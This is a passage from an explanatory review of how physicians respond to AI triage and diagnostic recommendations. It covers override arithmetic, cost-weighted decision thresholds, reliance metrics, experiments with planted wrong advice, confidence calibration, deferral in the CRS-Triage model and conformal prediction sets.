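The physician in the middle column can tell wrong recommendations from right ones much better than chance, since she is six times as likely to override a wrong one. She still makes the results worse, because she overrides 90 of the 900 right recommendations (10%) and only 60 of the 100 wrong ones (60%).

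*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. A simplified version of that split applies to a physician who overrides 150 recommendations when only 100 are wrong. If she had picked the best possible 150, she would have corrected all 100 errors and spoiled 50 right answers, leaving 950 patients triaged correctly. Overriding too often therefore accounts for 50 wrongly triaged patients, and choosing the wrong recommendations to override accounts for another 80.

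The warning flags 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 14, and a flagged recommendation has a 61% chance of being wrong. With the warning, the number of errors the physician corrects rises only slightly, from 60 to 63. Nearly all the improvement comes from her overriding fewer correct recommendations.

The other 30 errors carry no flag, and she accepts every one. Without the warnings, she might have caught some of them. If she had overridden these at the same 60% rate as the rest, she would have corrected 18. Those 18 patients would be worse off because of the warning system, even though it improved the hospital's overall accuracy.

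If the physician cannot tell right advice from wrong, *s* equals *f*. Schoeffer and colleagues show that she can then never be expected to beat the tool. Overriding 10% of recommendations at random would bring the total in the example down to 820. She could easily miss this loss, because luck has a large effect on results over a few cases. In a task with two options, if a tool is right on 7 cases out of 10 and a person overrides 3 at random, the person still beats the tool about 18% of the time, so a few remembered successes are weak evidence that a physician's overrides are helping.

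Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. In one version, participants corrected 4.1% of all recommendations but replaced another 10.0%, which had been correct, with wrong answers, so accuracy fell to 61.5%. Their pattern of agreement with the AI was close to that of random guessing.

The formula treats *s* and *f* as fixed, but in practice they change. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe three ways this can happen. People may come to follow the tool too readily, start ignoring its alerts, or slowly learn when to believe it. Early mistakes can also make users sceptical of good advice later. A physician who acts on nine out of ten correct warnings in her first week may act on fewer after a month of false ones. Of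 the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

### When one kind of error is worse

Accuracy counts a haemorrhage left in the waiting room and a sprained ankle seen too early as one error each. Few physicians would. Let *C*ᵤₙ𝒹ₑᵣ be the harm from leaving a patient under-triaged and *C*ₒᵥₑᵣ the harm from raising one who was correctly placed, and let *p* be the chance that this patient's level is too low. Leaving the level alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*ᵤₙ𝒹ₑᵣ. Raising it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*ₒᵥₑᵣ. Raising is better when

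*p* > *C*ₒᵥₑᵣ / (*C*ₒᵥₑᵣ + *C*ᵤₙ𝒹ₑᵣ)

If under-triage is ten times as bad as over-triage, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is 25% at three to one and just under 5% at twenty to one. These ratios are illustrations, and somebody in the hospital has to choose the actual ratio.

This can reverse the conclusion about the physician in the example. Suppose all 100 errors were under-triage, each counting as 10 units of harm, and each mistaken override raised a patient's priority unnecessarily, counting as 1 unit.

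| | Correct levels | Units of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 1,000 |
| Overrides, no warnings | 870 | 490 |
| Overrides flagged cases she agrees with | 954 | 379 |
| Raises every flagged case | 925 | 345 |

The overrides reduced accuracy but halved the harm. She should also act on every warning, because flagged patients have a 61% chance of error, well above the threshold. Even her doubts about unflagged patients are worth acting on if they are as reliable as before. She would catch 18 of the 30 remaining errors and needlessly raise the levels of about 86 other patients, so the AI would be wrong in about 17% of the cases she doubts. Acting on those doubts as well would reduce the harm to roughly 250 units, but only about 858 levels would be correct.

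That last policy moves about 219 patients up, and a crowded department may have no room for them. Every patient who moves up delays somebody else, so over-triage does more harm as the queue grows, and a fixed ratio is reasonable only when few patients move up. Also, *p* is the chance of under-triage, not of any error. Most of the errors that Sax and colleagues counted in California were over-triage, so a physician who used their overall error rate of 32% as *p* would raise nearly everyone.

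Physicians' decisions about the bleeding patients in Alur and colleagues' study suggest that they already weigh errors this way. They admitted 86% of these patients, although only about 42% went on to have one of the bad outcomes. They admitted 99% of that group, but their decisions were right for just 55% of patients overall. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79% of patients but would have missed 27% of those who had a bad outcome. Per 100 patients, the physicians made about 35 more unnecessary admissions than that rule would have, and missed about 11 fewer patients who had a bad outcome. Their decisions were better than the rule if missing such a patient is worse than about three unnecessary admissions, and most people would accept that it is.

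### Two measures of reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures of how people respond to advice that differs from their first answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

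A physician can score 100% on either measure without judging the advice at all. One who always accepts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100%, and one who never changes her mind has an RSR of 100%. One who switches to the AI's answer at random, for example 30% of the time, has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two measures add up to 100% whenever switching is unrelated to who is right, so a sum well above 100% is evidence that the physician can tell when the AI is right.

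This casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' interpretations. They asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI whose advice was wrong on half of the chosen reviews. When the AI gave no explanations, RSR was 71.9%, which they took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was 29.6%, so the two sum to 101.5%. The sum would be about the same, 100%, if people simply kept their first answer equally often whether the advice was right or wrong.

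Physicians did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians answered written dermatology questions, first alone and then with answers from a language model that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, for a sum of 129%.

The two equal percentages hide very unequal numbers, however. Physicians held on to a right answer against wrong advice 31 times out of 48. They stuck with a wrong answer against right advice 61 times out of 171. In another 6 cases they dropped a right answer that the model shared. Working back from these counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything. They passed the test of discernment and failed the condition for useful overrides.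 (They also had no patient in front of them, which removed the main advantage a physician has over software.)

These measures are hard to obtain outside experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people give no independent answer before they see the AI's advice. A hospital that logs only the recommended and final levels can estimate *s* and *f* once it knows which levels were right. But it cannot distinguish physicians who changed their minds after seeing the advice from those who already agreed with it.

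### The comparison with a laboratory test

Physicians routinely act on laboratory results without being able to check the analyser. They know roughly how often a test is wrong, and their decisions still count as informed. On this argument, a physician who knows a triage tool's error rate can also make an informed decision to accept its advice.

The argument is strongest when the errors have no pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can pick out, from systematic ones, which a person might learn to recognise. If all errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the human or the AI. They cite an older example in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. A physician in that situation who insisted on evidence about each case before accepting the advice would only do harm. *In Search of Verifiability*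 (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. Accepting a triage level that turns out to be wrong may still have been a sound strategy.

Physicians combine a laboratory test result with what they already believe about the patient. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and negative in 90% of people without it. A positive result then means a 16% chance of disease for a patient whose prior risk was 2%, and a 90% chance for one whose prior risk was 50%. The physician can make this adjustment because the test is one piece of evidence. An AI triage level, however, is a conclusion that already takes into account the patient's age, pulse and complaint. If she lowers her estimate because the patient is young, she may be counting his youth twice.

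Laboratories also give warnings about single results. If red cells burst in the tube, the potassium reading can be falsely high, and the report may include a comment about the sample. The comparison with laboratory tests therefore partly supports the other side, since good laboratories give physicians more than an average error rate.

A tool's average error rate can misstate the risk for every patient. Suppose a tool errs on 5% of 800 younger patients and 30% of 200 older ones. Its overall error rate is 10%, which is too high for the younger patients and too low for the older ones. Because these errors are systematic, a physician who knows the pattern can use a patient's age to judge how likely the advice is to be wrong. Triage errors do seem to cluster, as ChatGPT Health's repeated failures on the asthma case suggest.

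A known error rate is a good reason to use a tool, and sometimes the only reason a physician has for accepting a particular triage level. The rate should at least be for similar patients, with under-triage counted separately.

She can also learn about an individual patient from an examination that finds nothing. The physician in the example has doubts about 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When she examines a patient and has no doubts, the chance of an error falls from 10% to 4.7% (40 of the 850 such patients in every 1,000). If all the errors are under-triage and missing one is ten times as bad as raising a patient's level needlessly, a 10% chance of error justifies raising the level but a 4.7% chance does not. She therefore has a reason to accept this patient's level that the average error rate alone would not have given her.

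## Experiments in which physicians were given wrong advice

The override rates in the examples above were invented, but several research teams have measured real ones by showing physicians wrong AI advice and recording how they responded. Nearly all of these studies concern diagnosis or treatment, and no published trial appears to have given physicians deliberately wrong AI triage levels. Sibilio and colleagues note that triage research has often focused on the triage systems and overlooked the biases of the clinicians who use them.

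The closest study with physicians is *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Its 35 participants were physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) with trauma training. They decided which lifesaving interventions injured patients needed, in some cases with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Triage nurses using the ESI also start by checking whether a patient needs a lifesaving intervention, but the participants in this study chose treatments and did not rank patients by urgency.

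In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public judged cases before and after getting advice from a symptom-checker app. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 21 times out of 29 (72%). When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched 63 times out of 170 (37%). These rates add up to 109%, only a little above the 100% expected from people who cannot tell good advice from bad. This is weak evidence about physicians, who know far more medicine.

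### Planted errors in a diagnostic trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the most direct tests, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues in Lahore ran in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

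The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the model's unmodified recommendations, which the researchers treated as error-free. The other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specified subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

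Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had seen scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. Over six cases with three planted errors, that is about one extra wrong diagnosis per physician.

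The 14-point average probably understates the effect on the flawed cases, because the other three cases had correct advice in both groups. If both groups performed equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases. This is a rough calculation from a small trial, but it is a better estimate of the effect of reading a wrong recommendation than the 14-point average.

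The result shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong advice, but not whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, also enrolled only trained physicians. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to untrained physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a different remedy, traffic-light warnings, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

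### The missing control groups

Both groups in the Lahore trial had AI advice, so the 14-point gap between them combines two effects. Wrong advice can mislead physicians who would have been right alone, and it also leaves them without the help that the other group got from correct advice. If physicians without any AI would have averaged 78%, correct advice added about 7 points and flawed advice took away about 5. If they would have averaged 73%, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap came from the benefit of correct advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial had no such group.

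Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also objected that any inaccurate information has this effect. A physician who reads a wrong statement in a referral letter may reach a wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

A control group that received the same wrong text, attributed to a human colleague, would show whether the source of the advice matters. If its scores fell as far as those of the physicians who thought the text came from ChatGPT, the source made no difference and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they fell less far, the difference would be due to the extra weight physicians give to a machine. Some physicians should also receive correct advice attributed to a colleague, because people might follow one source more than the other, whether it is right or wrong. A group given no advice would show how far the wrong advice lowered scores below what physicians achieve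 unaided.

One treatment study did compare wrong AI advice with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined decisions about treating acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Clinicians were significantly less accurate when they saw inaccurate AI predictions than when they saw none. They more often treated patients who did not need it and more often failed to treat patients who did. Physicians showed the same pattern as advanced practice providers but were less affected. This comparison does not answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because nobody in the study received the same wrong predictions from a human source.

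Whether a physician misled by software would have been misled by the same advice from anyone matters for prevention, though it makes little difference to the patient. If the source is irrelevant, teaching physicians to verify claims from any source will help more than teaching them about the weaknesses of language models.

### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

A physician who cannot see an error at the time might still learn from what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 working physicians, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician decided whether to give a drug still under development to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician saw only this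 label before each decision and learned immediately afterward whether the patient recovered.

Recovery did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers measured effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates, so the right answers were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

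| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Working drug:** effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "less sensitive" group of 30 than in the "highly sensitive" group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer of each physician's patients recovered. The physicians believed the drug worked less well in the "less sensitive" group because they overrated its effect in the "highly sensitive" group. Their rating for the "less sensitive" group was almost exactly right.

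Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians had the information they needed to reject the classification but did not use it. This conclusion is somewhat harsh for the first experiment. An average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, two groups with the same true recovery rate will differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A physician who began by trusting the label could therefore end up with some doubt about it but no proof that it was wrong. The physicians also had no other information about the patients, so following the label at the start was reasonable.

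The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. An average physician gave the drug to about 34 patients and withheld it from about 26, and patients recovered equally often in both groups. That record does not come close to supporting ratings of 47 and 68 for a useless drug. Part of the error probably has nothing to do with AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show how much the labels added to the error. But the labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, because nothing else distinguished the patients.

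These results give some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern when anonymous internet users did the same task without being told explicitly that the classification came from an AI. A label may be enough to produce the effect, whoever or whatever assigned it, but a direct test would need to vary the source within a single group of physicians.

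In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more. Asking physicians whether they trust a triage tool may therefore reveal little about how far they follow it.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very artificial. It also concerned treatment, and participants made no first judgement that the advice could contradict. The task was easier than triage in one respect, because participants learned every outcome immediately, while a physician who accepts a triage level may never hear what happened to a patient who was admitted or went home. A wrong label can also lead to care that produces less evidence of the error. The "less sensitive" patients received fewer doses, so participants had fewer chances to see the drug work. Similarly, a patient wrongly placed at level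 3 may have fewer early tests that could show the mistake.

### Low rates and what they are rates of

Two studies of diagnosis by pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, report much lower rates of harm. Both used the real errors of a working AI model and had the same people assess the same material with and without its help.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI's predictions, making 560 assisted estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one form of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side after seeing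 a wrong prediction. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong estimate after seeing a correct prediction.

AI help brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. At the 25% threshold, however, experts who changed their answers in the AI's direction lost more right answers than they gained. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and an expert who said 27% the first time could easily say 23% two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

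*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases. Each pathologist read every case once with AI and once without, in randomised order and at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Under the researchers' strict definition, harm occurred when a pathologist who was right without AI adopted a wrong AI prediction. This happened in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

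The figure is so low mainly because the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In those 120, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's error 93 times (77.5%) and was correct 26 times. But in 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the software did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The share of all decisions that wrong advice spoils is the product of three numbers:

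share spoiled = (share of advice that is wrong) × (share of those cases the physician gets right alone) × (share of those right answers she gives up)

Only the last number measures how well a physician resists wrong advice. The first depends on the tool, and the second on whether the tool fails on cases physicians find easy or hard. A study that divides by all assisted decisions reports the product of all three. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows the same calculation.

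| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of | Lung pathology | Dermatology questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All assisted decisions | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 17 of 736 (2.3%) |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 12 of 120 (10%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Right unaided answers that met wrong advice | 12 of at most 39 (at least 31%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In both studies, physicians who were right on their own were wrong with AI in roughly a third of the cases where the advice was wrong (bottom row). The share may be higher in the lung trial, because some of the 26 answers that pathologists got right with AI may have been wrong without it. The dermatology physicians appear ten times as vulnerable in the top row, but most of that difference disappears in the bottom row. The counts are small. If all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, the 120 wrong predictions came from just 15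 cases.

The 7% in Rosbach and colleagues' study belongs in the top row. If the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% line for 4 of the 20 images, the experts saw a wrong prediction 112 times, and the 38 lost answers would be 34% of those. If it was wrong on 8 images, the share would be 17%. The researchers note that their 7% is within the 6 to 11% range that an earlier review found across several medical specialties. That agreement shows little about the physicians unless the tools in those studies were wrong about equally often.

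Even so, about 40 wrong diagnoses became right in the assisted reading with the lung pathology tool for every right answer lost to a wrong prediction. The pathologists were right in 91.7% of cases and would have been right in 97.7% if they had accepted every prediction. The 0.2% is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but a physician who wants to know whether she would notice an error in a single recommendation needs the bottom row.

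The Lahore trial cannot provide that figure because nobody recorded what its physicians thought before they saw the advice. A physician in the flawed group who gave a wrong diagnosis may have abandoned a right one or never had one. The pathology studies did record each reader's unaided answer, but at least two weeks apart from the assisted one, so the two can also differ because readers are inconsistent. The lung trial gives some idea of how often this happens. In 32 pairs of readings, a pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it, and 20 of those pairs did not meet the strict definition of harm from the AI.

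### What changes the rate

Time pressure in an emergency department might make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The number of right answers lost to wrong advice was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 in each condition. But the experts moved closer to the AI's predictions when they had to hurry. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

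The researchers also argue that time pressure made the errors worse. Estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with a countdown, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without. With so few cases and so much variation between them, that gap could easily be chance. A countdown for one image is also milder than the pressure in a crowded department, which comes from the queue and lasts all shift. In earlier experiments outside medicine, people under time pressure relied on automation more in some cases and less in others. Having more time doesn't guarantee safety either, as the physicians in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a triage decision usually takes.

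The evidence on experience is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers invented the AI's suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
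| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions. With wrong ones, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. As in triage, the radiologists had to choose a category on an ordered scale. Like the Lahore trial, however, the study compared right advice with wrong advice, and these figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

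Rosbach and colleagues also found that people with more experience relied less on the AI, which helps only when the advice is wrong. In the lung trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points of accuracy from the AI and senior ones 4.4, so the people most likely to be misled may also have the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, draws the same conclusion from earlier research and reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists in subtle cases. A hospital that kept a triage tool away from junior doctors would protect them from its errors but lose much of its benefit.

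Physicians' confidence is a poor guide to who is at risk of following wrong advice. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study were more confident with AI (3.64 out of 5) than without it (3.30), and those who felt more confident while using it also followed it more closely. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely on the AI slightly less. A physician who feels sure after reading the advice may feel that way only because the advice persuaded them.

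What physicians know about the tool probably also matters. Chanda and colleagues did not tell participants in advance that some answers and citations were wrong. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had tested their AI, and suspect that physicians assumed it was validated. They expect that a label such as "experimental" would have made people take the contrary outcomes more seriously, but they did not test one.

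Experiments also expose physicians to errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group in Lahore were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography study. A physician who catches one planted error may become suspicious and check the rest. She would have less reason to check if her department's tool were wrong one time in fifty, so these experiments may underestimate how often physicians accept any one error.

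How subtle the AI's error is affects the result, because subtle errors are harder to notice and often occur in cases that physicians also find difficult. In the lung trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong (68%), compared with about 17% of readings overall. The AI's wrong advice could therefore change few right answers to wrong ones. Researchers who plant errors in cases that physicians usually get right will see more of these changes, even if the errors are easier to spot. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave less weight to the AI's poorer predictions but still moved towards them. The Lahore trial used only subtle errors, so it cannot show how many physicians would have caught obvious ones.

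Triage errors are likely to be hardest to catch when they are only one level off. If a tool assigned level 5 to the woman with abdominal pain, most physicians would probably object, but a physician who had not yet looked at her vital signs might well accept level 3.

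## Warnings on the single case: confidence scores, second models and deferral

Triage software can also warn physicians by flagging or withholding the recommendations with the lowest confidence scores. But these scores can fail to separate wrong recommendations from right ones even when their percentages are perfectly accurate.

### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a triage tool chooses the right level for 900 of 1,000 patients and displays "90% confident" every time. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. But the 100 errors get the same score as the 900 right answers, so the score has no discrimination, meaning it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

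Now suppose 800 of the patients are straightforward and 200 are difficult. Three tools recommend the same levels but report their confidence differently.

| | 800 straightforward patients | 200 difficult patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels that are right | 98% | 58% |
| Confidence shown by tool A | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence shown by tool B | 98% | 58% |
| Confidence shown by tool C | 70% | 40% |

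Tools A and B are both calibrated, but only B helps with a single patient. Its low score means a 42% chance of error, and its high score means a 2% chance. Tool C's percentages are wrong, but it separates patients with a higher risk of error from those with a lower risk as well as B does. A hospital could correct tool C by checking past results and relabelling its 70% scores as 98% and its 40% scores as 58%. Tool A gives every patient the same score, so the hospital could not repair it this way.

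Researchers measure the two properties separately. For calibration, they group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for tools A and B and 0.26 for C. For discrimination, they calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Tool A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B and C both score about 0.86.

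Real systems can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), an employee of a legal AI company, had language models predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Combining one model's paragraph-by-paragraph estimates with statistical formulas raised the calibration error from 0.16 to 0.46, while its ability to rank cases by outcome hardly changed (0.83 to 0.82). The formulas used the training data's violation rate of about 90%, but only half of the test cases were violations. Adjusting a single number removed nearly all of the calibration error.

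Therefore, even if a vendor says its triage tool is well calibrated, the physician still doesn't know how well the confidence score picks out errors, which is her main question.

### CRS-Triage

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to build such a score for emergency triage. Its model makes one prediction from the structured record (age, mode of arrival, vital signs and similar fields) and another from the text of the chief complaint. It then combines the two and checks whether the result is good enough to show.

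It begins by scoring how far it can rely on each source. The score for the record is the share of fields that staff have filled in, weighted by importance. If the respiratory rate carried 2 of 10 units of weight and were the only field missing, the score would be 0.8. The score for the text depends on its length, how clearly it points to one triage level, and how much evidence the model finds in it.

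The model then measures how far the two predictions disagree, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the vital signs of the woman with abdominal pain suggested level 2 with 70% probability and level 3 with 30%, while the words "abdominal pain" suggested level 2 with 20% and level 3 with 80%. The disagreement score would be about 0.19. This is fairly low, even though the predictions favour different levels, because both treat levels 2 and 3 as possible.

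Finally, the model turns these quantities into a confidence score *s* between 0 and 1. The score also takes in the gap between the two most likely levels, so a near tie can lower it. The hospital chooses a threshold *τ*, and the rule is:

give the predicted level if *s* ≥ *τ*; defer if *s* < *τ*

During training, Qiang and colleagues penalised their model three times as heavily for under-triage as for over-triage, and multiplied the penalty by the number of levels missed. Placing a level 2 patient at level 4 therefore carried six times the penalty of placing a level 3 patient at level 2. With equal penalties, the model under-triaged 13.0% of patients in MIMIC-IV-ED, a public dataset of 418,100 adult emergency visits, and over-triaged 12.6%. At three to one, the rates were 9.6% and 15.1%, and at five to one, they were 8.0% and 18.5%. The total number of errors hardly changed between equal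 penalties and three to one, so the heavier penalty mainly replaced under-triage with over-triage.

Deferral reduced errors among the patients who still received a triage level. The table compares giving every patient a level with 80% coverage, where the model defers the least certain fifth of cases. The team also trained and tested the model separately on MC-MED, a second emergency dataset.

| | Level for everyone | 80% coverage |
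| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, under-triaged | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, average penalty | 0.406 | 0.208 |
| MC-MED, under-triaged | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| MC-MED, any error | 27.5% | 17.1% |

At 90% coverage, the average penalty on MIMIC-IV-ED was 0.291, so deferring the first tenth of patients achieved more than deferring the second.

These rates have different denominators, which makes the benefit look slightly smaller than it is. Out of 100 patients in MIMIC-IV-ED, the model would under-triage about 10. If it defers 20 of the 100, it under-triages about 4 of the 80 it still assigns a level, and the other 6 are among the 20 deferred. Deferring a fifth of patients therefore catches about three-fifths of the under-triage, and the rest reaches the physician as ordinary recommendations.

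On MIMIC-IV-ED, a correct prediction had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 81% of the time. The figure for ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was roughly 61%, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Simpler methods achieved much of CRS-Triage's gain. Deferring the patients whose most likely triage level had the lowest probability cut the average penalty from 0.406 to 0.315, and a rule that accounted for the penalties for different errors cut it to 0.239.

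The reliability score checks whether a field is filled in, not whether the value is right, so a pulse entered as 80 instead of 120 counts as fully available. The model might still detect a conflict with the complaint. When Qiang and colleagues swapped patients' complaints for those of patients at other triage levels, the disagreement score was higher for an altered record than an unaltered one 82% of the time. But if nobody asks the woman about her last period, the omission leaves no empty field and no conflict for the model to detect.

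A bigger problem is that the right answer in both datasets is the level staff recorded at triage. Sax and colleagues classed about a third of such levels in California as mistriage. The model's confidence score therefore predicts agreement with the staff. If nurses regularly under-triage a certain kind of patient, the model can learn to do the same with high confidence. The data also cannot show whether passing difficult cases to a nurse would help, because the recorded level is always counted as correct. No clinician used the tool in the study.

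### A set of levels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction returns every triage level that remains plausible for the patient and limits how often the right level will be missing from that set.

The hospital first takes, say, 99 patients whose correct levels it knows. For each, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct level. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest. To allow an error rate *α* of 10%, it takes the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90 as the cut-off. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient will contain every level to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

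Suppose the model gives the woman with abdominal pain a 55% probability of level 3, 40% of level 2 and 5% of level 4. An ordinary display shows "3", while the conformal display shows "2 or 3", so the physician learns that the case was close and that the likely mistake is under-triage. A red light or a low percentage would tell the physician only that the case was close.

The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 99. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new patients together would not change the statistics. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, in which case the set contains the right level. The guarantee holds even with a bad model, which will produce larger sets.

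But the 10% is an average over all patients, and a physician could easily misread it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients receive a two-level set that always includes the right level, and the other 500 receive a single level. All 100 permitted errors could then fall on the single levels, so the recommendations that look most certain would be wrong 20% of the time.

Researchers also don't agree on whether prediction sets help people make better decisions. Saka cites a warning by Hullman and colleagues that giving reviewers these sets doesn't automatically improve their decisions, but also an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. In triage, the physician still has to choose one level. Always picking the more urgent one would reduce under-triage but lengthen the queue.

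### When the share of sick patients changes

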